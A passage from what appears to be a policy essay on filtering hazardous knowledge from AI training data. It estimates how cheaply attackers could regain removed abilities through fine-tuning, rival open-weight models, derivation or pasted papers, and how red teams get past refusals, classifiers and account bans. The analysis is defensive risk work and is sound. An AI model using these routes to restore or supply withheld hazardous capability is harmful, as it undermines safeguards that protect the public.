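A filter may matter little when other developers don't use one, as Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks and the version without the cuts solved 90.5%, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, solved 85.7%. Anyone who wanted the removed ability could get about half of it back by using DeepSeek's model, without any derivation or fine-tuning. The cut may have met Moonshot's own modest aim, but it didn't make this kind of hacking ability harder to obtain.

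The example is only loosely about pretraining. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows pretraining), so the cuts came after Kimi K3 had already learned what it did in pretraining. Most of the hacking ability came with the later training, though, since Kimi K3 solved only 33.3% of the same tasks. The comparison with DeepSeek would have much the same consequence if Moonshot had filtered the pretraining data instead.

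A developer can't raise *M* alone, because *M* depends on the most capable unfiltered model a person can use, and that model may belong to a company with no interest in filtering. Even if no open-weight model has the knowledge today, an unfiltered one may appear soon. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. Models that people can use only through a company's service are a less convenient substitute, since the company can screen prompts and close accounts.

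### When the derivation cost matters

How hard the knowledge is to derive determines the level of protection only if relevant data, documents and unfiltered models are all out of reach. This could be true of a company's unpublished trade secret, or of an unpublished result known to a few laboratories. It could also be true of a published subject if every major developer filtered it and publishers or archives restricted the papers, but nobody has managed that for a whole field. Most of the text that developers can filter came from the internet, where other people can find it too.

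A company that serves a filtered model without releasing its weights can refuse to let users fine-tune it, or can inspect their fine-tuning data, which makes *T* very high. Users can still find a paper elsewhere and paste it into the prompt, although the company can screen for that. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't close off any of these routes.

For a beginner who doesn't know which papers to look for and can't tell a good dataset from a bad one, the model's own reasoning may well be the easiest way to fill the gap, even when the knowledge is public.

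### Controlling access to data

If the other routes are too easy, governments or research institutions could try to make them harder. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for biology by controlling the data before any developer can train on it. It sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data could contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The provider would manage and record access at level 1, also verify users' identities at level 2, approve each use at level 3, and screen users in advance at level 4.

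For the two highest levels, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved researchers run their code on the data without removing it, and staff check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. For hazardous biology, the operators would also have to stop users from taking the weights of a model trained on the data, since the weights could contain much of the protected information.

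Controls like these would raise *T* directly. Fine-tuning costs under $100 in the estimates above only because someone else has already paid for the data, and a person who can't get it would have to produce it in a laboratory, which takes money and expertise. The controls could also raise *M*, because developers who don't filter couldn't train on the data either. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that adequate control of the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would reduce concerns about releasing models openly.

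However, the proposal covers only newly created data, so it would mainly protect future discoveries. It would do little to raise *S* for existing knowledge, since sequences and papers that are already public would stay public. The protein models could regain what they had lost for under $80 because most of the necessary data is public.

The levels also assume that a model needs data closely related to an ability in order to acquire it, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge needs testing. If models can generalise well enough from unrestricted data, the levels would need revising. The protein experiments give mixed evidence. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some families of viruses, the loss of ability was mostly limited to those families. They conclude that their models relied on data from a family to become good at predicting its proteins, which they find encouraging for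 data controls. But the partial recovery from non-viral measurements shows that restricted data isn't always the only source of an ability, and their models are far smaller than the ones a government would worry about.

Trusted research environments with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund one that small laboratories could use. Researchers would also wait longer for data. Committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request, so the proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body.

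Delays could be most harmful during an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. Somebody would still have to decide whether an outbreak was significant, though, and in the first weeks researchers may need the data to find that out.

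The controls would also have to be international. If one country with a large biology sector published data that the others restricted, a person anywhere could fine-tune a model on it for little more than the cost of the computing.

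## How much partial protection is worth

A filter that makes hazardous knowledge harder to derive deters some people, while others can still derive it, so the harm it prevents depends on whom it deters. To estimate that harm, a developer needs to know how many people would try to derive the knowledge, how much money, skill and patience each has, how likely they are to succeed in misusing it once they have it, and how much harm a success would do.

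### A thousand would-be attackers

The expected harm from a group of *n* people with similar resources is *n* × *g* × *q* × *D*, where *g* is each person's chance of getting the knowledge, *q* is the chance that someone who has it causes harm with it, and *D* is the harm each success does. The total expected harm is the sum over all groups. A filter mostly lowers *g*.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse some piece of knowledge. 900 of them have $1,000 each, 90 have $30,000 and ten have $1 million. Any of them could get it from an unfiltered model for a few dollars. With the filter, the cheapest route left is a derivation that costs $110,000, as in the earlier example with a 1% success rate. Only the ten richest can afford that, so the filter stops 99% of the attackers.

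But people with more money can usually do more with the knowledge, since they can buy equipment and hire help. The table assumes that they are much more likely to succeed and that every success does the same harm.

| Budget | People | Chance of success with the knowledge | Expected successes, no filter | Expected successes, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 900 | 0.001% | 0.009 | 0 |
| $30,000 | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0 |
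| $1 million | 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 1 | 0.9 |

The filter stops 990 people but removes only about 10% of the expected harm, because the other ten account for 90% of it. If all 1,000 had the same chance of success, the filter would remove 99%. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real hazard. Which case applies matters far more than the exact cost of the derivation, since doubling that cost to $220,000 would change neither result.

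The sharp cut-off is too simple, because $110,000 is an average. Someone with $30,000 can afford 27 attempts at $1,100 each, which gives a 24% chance of success. About 21 of the 90 would therefore get the knowledge, and the filter would remove 8% of the expected harm instead of 10%. But those 21 would have little money left to act on it, so the true figure is probably between 8% and 10%.

Skill also affects who can afford to derive the knowledge. In the earlier example, being able to rule out most of the wrong answers cheaply reduced the cost from $110,000 to $21,900. A specialist with $30,000 could therefore afford it when a beginner with $90,000 could not.

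The example may also credit the filter with stopping people who would have failed anyway. If checking each candidate answer costs $1,000 on top of $100 of inference, the 900 poorest people can't afford even one attempt, with or without the filter.

Another correction favours the filter. Some of the ten richest people would succeed without an AI model, by hiring specialists. Suppose this accounts for 0.85 of their 0.9 expected successes, and nobody else would succeed without a model. Then an unfiltered model adds about 0.15 expected successes and a filtered one adds 0.05. The filter removes a tenth of all the harm but two thirds of the harm the model causes.

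### Estimating risk from the effort it takes

A developer can do a similar calculation with time in place of money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for the safeguards on a served model, such as refusals, classifiers that block requests, and account bans. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets "tolerably low" risk as its standard for misuse, the same kind of modest aim that a filter has.

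Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate *a*, the number of attempts to cause harm each year, and *D*, the damage if one succeeds. The experts also estimate how long people would persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with the time spent. Expected harm per year is then

*a* × *D* × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

A red team, people the developer pays to get past the safeguards, then measures how long it takes to get a given set of hazardous requests answered. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker finishes on day 50 instead of day 20. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 50, the safeguards prevent four fifths of the successes that would otherwise have occurred.

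The developer runs the calculation without the model, with the unprotected model and with the protected model. It has to justify the difference in risk between the protected model and no model.

The same method could work for a filter, using the time a derivation takes instead of the time needed to get past the safeguards. This would be harder to arrange than a contest to fool a classifier, because the red team would have to derive something its members didn't already know.

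The method assumes that attempts are independent, that their number is the same every year, and that the AI affects risk only through time. Clymer and colleagues admit that these assumptions are doubtful and call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they still prefer it to no model. For filtering, the bigger problem is that the method covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It assumes that the AI can raise the risk substantially only by helping them. In the example above, this excludes the ten people who cause 90% of the expected harm. A developer could justify leaving them out only by showing that the AI gives them no significant help.

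The method also relies on a developer who can react. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, somebody finds a trick that defeats all the safeguards at once. Risk takes about three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers need time to do the work, so a developer who restricts access within a month acts soon enough. If somebody published the knowledge missing from a filtered model, a company that serves the model could restrict access in the same way, but the developer of an open-weight model could not.

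### Thresholds that already refer to skill and resources

Companies' rules for dangerous capabilities often depend on who could do what with a model's help. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. The next level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because its weaknesses limit how far it can "substitute for scarce human expertise".

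President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used similar language. It covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire such weapons.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had participants play a fictional attacker with a set budget. The attacker was usually a lone man with $7,500, but in the nuclear case was a smuggler with $75,000. The study also set minimum and maximum education levels for participants. A derivation that cost $110,000 on average would exceed either attacker's budget.

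Filtering suits thresholds like CB-1 better than ones like CB-2. It can keep a model from learning published know-how that a beginner lacks, but an expert's rare ability to invent something new is closer to general reasoning, which a developer wants to preserve.

### How much time and expertise limit people today

Filtering can only remove help that an unfiltered model would give, so its value depends partly on how much help that is. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, which compare people given a model with people given only the internet on the same tasks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. That trial had groups of eight to ten people and lasted up to two days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that early trials were small, possibly unrepresentative and soon out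 of date.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received training only in safety and in using AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

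The group with AI did get further in the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

Taken at face value, the result suggests that filtering offers little protection, since people who gain little from an unfiltered model have little to lose from a filter. Many readers concluded that hands-on skill was the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many participants had lacked a workable plan. In one task, participants had to choose materials from a list and a method for combining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials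 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

So the success rate in the lab may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. Much of the difficulty came from the models giving wrong advice that the beginners couldn't recognize as wrong. A filter is supposed to put beginners in roughly that position, so this is the best available evidence that missing knowledge in a model stops real people. The same analysis also gives reason for caution, because models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

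Models already helped beginners a lot in 2025 with biology tasks done on a computer, which need no manual skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (the plausible range is 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered accuracy. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol in virology, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

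Planning an attack requires more than answering biology questions, and the results there are more mixed. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released and some with an ordinary search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used. The study counted the model as giving material uplift only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise a plan. The model met that standard for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Yet the graders judged its teaching to be at expert level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, so good instruction apparently didn't always lead to a much better plan than a search engine did. Nobody carried out any of the plans,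 so the grades are predictions.

Specialists gain from models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, a filter would affect chemists who want to do biology as well as beginners, and would probably affect biologists less.

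The same pattern appears in harmless work. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) set 673 German IT apprentices tasks that their training hadn't covered and gave some of them access to AI. Access raised performance on those tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points. Lack of training is a barrier for ordinary tasks, and models with the relevant knowledge lower it a good deal.

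None of these trials compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The design of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) would suit such a comparison. METR, which evaluates AI models, randomly gave people either a newer or an older Claude model and eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold saving in human time. Giving one group a model with some family of algorithms filtered out of its training data, and the other group an otherwise identical unfiltered model, would show how much human time the filter adds.

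### Time for defenders

A filter can be worth having even if everyone it stops eventually gets the knowledge. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that trying to keep a dangerous ability from spreading forever is hopeless, because matching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. She proposes using the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for what people know attackers will soon be able to do. For biology, her tentative examples include better screening of orders for genetic material, stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum drugs and faster detection of outbreaks.

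To see why such a delay is valuable, suppose that a piece of knowledge causes $10 million of expected harm a year once it is out, and that a defence able to stop all of the harm takes three years to build.

If the knowledge gets out today and defenders start today, the expected harm is $30 million. If a filter holds the knowledge back for two years and defenders still start today, the expected harm is $10 million. If defenders instead wait until the knowledge is out, the expected harm is $30 million again, but it comes two years later.

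So a filter helps defenders only if they know what is coming and act on it. This is why Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities as well as modest efforts to slow their spread. She thought that the companies' testing had already given enough warning about models that help novices make known pathogens. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* puts the average lag of open-weight models at about three months, which is how long the buffer lasts without a filter. Hardly any of Toner's defences could be ready that quickly, so an extra year would be worth a lot.

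Filtering also seems a fairly mild way to gain time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and stresses that the controls took decades of diplomacy and inspections. Knowledge has no such bottleneck, so a government would have to watch a great many people to control it as tightly. A developer can filter its own training data without watching anybody, though this also withholds knowledge from some of the people building defences.

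Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, put more weight on defences, meaning anything that reduces the harm from an ability that has already spread. They point out that controlling the spread gets harder as more companies develop advanced models. In the formula above, a filter lowers *g* and most defences lower *q* or *D*, so the two approaches complement each other.

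Toner says she doesn't like our chances of adapting successfully if several new threats arrive within a few years or if the defences prove too hard to build.

### Being noticed

When a company hosts a model, each extra attempt gives it another chance to notice the user. If it notices 2% of attempts, it has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of noticing a user who makes 100. With an unfiltered model that answers correctly half the time, a user needs two attempts on average, and the company has only about a 4% chance of noticing a user who makes two.

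The success rate and the detection rate have to be combined, because the outcome depends on whether the user succeeds before the company notices. Suppose the company closes an account as soon as it notices an attempt, and the user has no other account. A persistent user then gets the answer before being noticed in 96% of cases if the success rate is 50%, and in 33% of cases if it is 1%. In this example, the filter and the monitoring together stop two thirds of users with unlimited money, none of whom the filter alone could stop.

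These figures are not very reliable, because the attempts may not be independent. Suppose nine users in ten phrase the question in a way that the monitoring never catches, and the company has a 20% chance of noticing each attempt by the rest. The average is still 2% per attempt, but after 100 attempts each, the company has noticed only about 10% of the users. Deriving a forbidden recipe may also look more innocent than asking an unfiltered model for it, because the user can ask a series of general chemistry questions without naming the recipe.

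Honest users ask many questions too. If the monitoring flagged 0.1% of harmless questions, a student who asked 100 would have about a 10% chance of being flagged. The company can't ban everyone it flags, so it needs either human reviewers or a milder response.

Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as a delay. One red team tries to get past the other safeguards, and each time its members do something that would have earned a ban, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new account to their total. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. Bans therefore slow down repeated attempts only if the identity checks are hard to get past. If a new account takes five minutes, the developer can ban the same person 50 times without slowing them down much.

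None of this helps with an open-weight model, because nobody is watching.

### Layers of defence

When safeguards fail for different reasons, the shares of attackers who get past each one multiply. If three such safeguards each let through one attacker in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. The laboratory trial is a real example with two barriers. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 48% had a workable plan and 41% of those carried it out, so 20% succeeded. Neither better advice nor better lab skills alone would have got everyone through.

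But this depends on the safeguards being independent. Suppose that 5% of attackers know a trick that gets past all three. Then about 5.1% get through instead of 0.1%, and improving any single safeguard makes almost no difference. Publishing a model's weights effectively gives everyone such a trick, and so does a rival's unprotected model.

A filter is useful mainly because it fails differently from other safeguards. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had, and fine-tuning it on the missing knowledge doesn't teach a beginner to use a laboratory. The overlap between a filter and a classifier is harder to judge. Both depend on the developer's idea of what is hazardous, so both would miss a dangerous topic that nobody thought of.

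### If one success is enough

Toner accepts the premise that one attack could kill thousands or millions of people. If so, partial protection should be judged by the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, rather than by how many attackers it stops.

In the example with 1,000 attackers, the chance of a catastrophe is about 65% without the filter and 61% with it. The critic is right that this is a dismal result, but it is due to the ten people with $1 million and a 9% chance of success each. If all 1,000 had a 0.1% chance, the filter would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 1%. So the objection is strong when a few capable people pose most of the danger, and weak when the danger comes from many people who are each unlikely to succeed.

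Partial protection is valuable even in the dismal case. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, a cut of nearly four percentage points saves about 3,700 lives on average, for a measure that adds little to the cost of training. If the objection were a reason to reject partial protection, it would also be a reason to reject vaccines that don't work for everyone and locks that a burglar can pick. It's a much better reason not to treat a filter as sufficient. The objection is also stronger if the first person to succeed publishes the knowledge.

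### If attackers switch routes

One valid but limited objection is that people who find one model useless will try another. The $110,000 in the example matters only if no rival's model gives the answer for less.

Some developers have begun to test whether a new model adds to the help already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares what novices achieved with Beam and with Kimi K3, a model they could already get. The Beam group scored lower on a planning exercise, so there was no sign that releasing Beam would add to the help already available. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, but Kimi K3 was still the right comparison for a decision about release. Comparing Beam with the internet alone would have counted help that Kimi K3 already gives as help added by Beam.

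If every developer measures its model against the most helpful one on the market, no developer has a reason to filter first, and the knowledge stays available everywhere. A filter that is worth nothing today becomes valuable if the last unfiltered model disappears or falls too far behind to be useful, so the case for filtering now depends partly on a prediction about what other developers will do. Even while an unfiltered model is available, some people won't switch to it, because they don't know which model has the knowledge or because they lack the hardware and skill to use it.

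### If a partial defence breeds false confidence

The more worrying possibility is that a filter makes people careless about other protections. Suppose that monitoring halves the expected harm from a served model and a filter removes 10%. Together they cut 100 units of harm to 45. If the company drops monitoring because it has the filter, 90 units remain, compared with 50 under monitoring alone. The filter might also lead the company to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. O'Brien thinks companies already overrate filtering in this way.

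There is a precedent in biosecurity, where many people took comfort in the idea that a beginner can't do laboratory work, however good the instructions. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) warns against relying too heavily on that idea, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The failure of the 2025 beginners looked like proof of the barrier, but the notebooks cast doubt on that.

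The usual reply is that false confidence comes from how people describe a safeguard, and that the remedy is to measure the safeguard's effect and publish the number. A company that has to write "this filter raises the cost for a beginner from $2,200 to $110,000, using this year's models" will find it harder to call its model safe. A safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe also helps, because the developer must list its assumptions and keep testing them after release. MCNAIR similarly urges Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments.

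Some of this testing has started. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines whether withholding part of the information about a biological AI tool still protects it when coding agents can try to reconstruct the rest. That is very close to the question about filters, and the answer can be checked by comparing the rebuilt tool with the original.

The reply is only partly convincing, though, because people can't use a number nobody has measured to limit their confidence. Until someone measures it, a cautious company would choose its other safeguards as if the filter weren't there.

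## How the protection shrinks as inference gets cheaper and models improve

Even a carefully measured derivation cost soon goes out of date, because each attempt gets cheaper and newer models get more of their attempts right. Cheaper inference reduces only the cost of generating answers, while more accurate models also reduce the number of answers that have to be tested. When answers have to be tested in the physical world, better models therefore matter far more than cheaper ones.

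### How much time a filter buys

Some knowledge costs only inference to derive, such as an algorithm that a computer can check for almost nothing. Suppose an unfiltered model produces it for *U* dollars, a filter multiplies that cost by *M*, and the price of inference falls by a factor of *k* every year. After *t* years, the filtered derivation costs *U* × *M* / *k*ᵗ. That equals the original *U* when *k*ᵗ = *M*, so the increase is gone after

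*t* = ln *M* / ln *k* years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *M* is 1,000 and prices fall tenfold a year, the increase lasts three years. If prices fall fiftyfold a year, it lasts about 1.8 years. With *M* at 30 and a tenfold fall, it lasts about a year and a half.

Protection time grows only with the logarithm of the derivation cost, so a much better filter adds little time. If inference prices fall tenfold a year, making the derivation ten times more expensive adds one year of protection, and doubling its cost adds less than four months.

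The filtered derivation stays *M* times as expensive as the unfiltered one, but as prices fall, people with a given budget can eventually afford it. Suppose the unfiltered answer costs $2 and the filtered one $2,000, and prices fall tenfold a year. Someone with $2,000 doesn't wait at all, and someone with $20 waits two years. Someone with 20 cents waits four years instead of one, so the filter delays them by three. The formula gives the longest delay a filter can cause, and people who could easily afford the unfiltered answer face a shorter delay or none.

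### How fast inference prices are falling

The most relevant estimate of *k* comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports the group's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

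Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The rate of decline also slowed with time since a model first reached the score, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up.

Other researchers get different numbers, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed benchmark score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token at constant quality fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, which makes *k* about 1.7.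 Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, similarly found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

The choice among these estimates makes an enormous difference to the time a filter buys:

| What *k* measures | *k* | Years bought if *M* = 30 | Years bought if *M* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a score that models have only just reached (Roodman and Bye) | 75 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
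| Cost of a score, on average (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Cost of a score that models reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Price per token at constant quality (Zhu) | 1.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 |

Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest model and setting at each moment. Someone trying to derive removed knowledge can also choose the cheapest model, so 13 is probably a better guide than 1.7. If the rate declines steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over the first two years, prices drop by a factor of 30 in about 11 months, not the 16 months the average rate implies. So a filter with a small *M* may fail sooner than expected if only the newest models can do the derivation.

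The figure of 13 may also be too high for filtered knowledge. Zhu tested nine benchmarks for signs that models had seen the questions during training, and the results for six were consistent with that. A cheap new model might therefore match an expensive old one partly by recalling answers, which it couldn't do if a filter had removed the subject from its training text.

Prices may not keep falling. Zhu's index showed no fall between January and July 2026. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which could keep prices up. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected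 that investors are subsidising today's low prices. Such subsidies would matter less to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware than to someone who pays a company per token.

### Why a cheaper token can mean a more expensive answer

The inference cost of an attempt is the price per token times the number of tokens, and reasoning models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compares eight such models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, up to 28 times more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more to run on the whole set of tasks, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens.

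The number of tokens also varies when a user sends one model the same question repeatedly. Zou reports differences of up to 9.7 times between runs. So a person can't tell from a price list how many attempts a fixed budget will buy.

Newer models, though, have needed fewer tokens to do the same work. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, gives an example from university-level mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens at a high reasoning setting to solve about 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 solved the same share with 5 million tokens at a low setting. At a constant price per token, the answers would have become almost nine times cheaper in eight months.

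A user who keeps moving to harder problems and longer reasoning may still see bills rise while token prices fall. But a removed fact doesn't get harder to derive, so the relevant comparison for a filter is what old and new models cost on the same problem.

Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data were too uncertain to show whether it had risen or fallen. The data included only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that this had been the same in earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest models, so they aren't enough to confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

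### The $110,000 derivation again

Falling prices affect only the inference part of a derivation cost. In the earlier example, an attempt costs $100 in inference, each answer costs $1,000 to check, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The table gives the effect of cheaper tokens and a better model on the total:

| Change | Cost of one attempt and check | Expected attempts | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
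| None | $1,100 | 100 | $110,000 |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | $1,010 | 100 | $101,000 |
| Free tokens | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Success rate ten times higher | $1,100 | 10 | $11,000 |
| Success rate ten times higher and tokens ten times cheaper | $1,010 | 10 | $10,100 |

A tenfold fall in token prices cuts the total cost by 8%, because $100,000 of that total goes to checking and would remain even if inference were free. A tenfold rise in the success rate cuts the total by 90%, because a person who needs fewer attempts also needs fewer checks.

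Even if tokens were free, the potter would still need 200 days of firing at a success rate of 1%. A model that is right one time in ten would cut this to 20 days because the potter would need fewer attempts. Better models can therefore shorten physical testing even if they don't speed up each test.

The time-bought formula can be badly wrong for knowledge that needs physical testing. The filter multiplies the potter's cost by 50, from $2,200 to $110,000. At *k* = 10, the formula estimates that this increase would last 1.7 years, but cheaper tokens alone would never undo it. How long the protection lasts depends almost entirely on how quickly the success rate rises.

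Another reader similarly pointed out that Roodman and Bye's figures for the cost of reaching a benchmark score leave out retries, verification and the person who has to sign off on the result. The reader calls the total "the price of trust" and expects it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### How fast success rates are rising

The best-known measure of model improvement is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates a human time for each task, most of which involve software, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and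 are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon in METR's original data doubled every four months, or grew about eightfold a year. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

As a rough calculation, suppose the odds of success on a fixed problem rise in proportion to the time horizon, although a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into a higher success rate on a particular derivation. A success rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. After a year of eightfold growth in the horizon, the odds are 8 to 99, a success rate of about 7%. After two years they are 64 to 99, or about 39%. With checking at $1,000 and inference still at $100, the derivation cost would fall from $110,000 to about $15,000 after one year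 and $2,800 after two, not far above the $2,200 that an unfiltered model's answer costs today.

This calculation assumes that the time horizon is a consistent scale, which is only partly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the models' early progress look less impressive. Elsewhere on the scale, difficulty rose fairly steadily, so the problem matters less for growth on longer tasks.

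The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, including attempts where they failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are all off by about as much as people differ from one another. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

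A bigger problem is that these trends describe ordinary models, and a filtered model may improve more slowly on the subject it lacks. In the experiment on reinventing algorithms, a model that reasoned at length did far better than one that didn't, but without hints it still failed every time on half of the algorithms. Success rates on such problems might stay near zero for several generations of models, then jump once a model can find the missing idea.

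### From software to the laboratory

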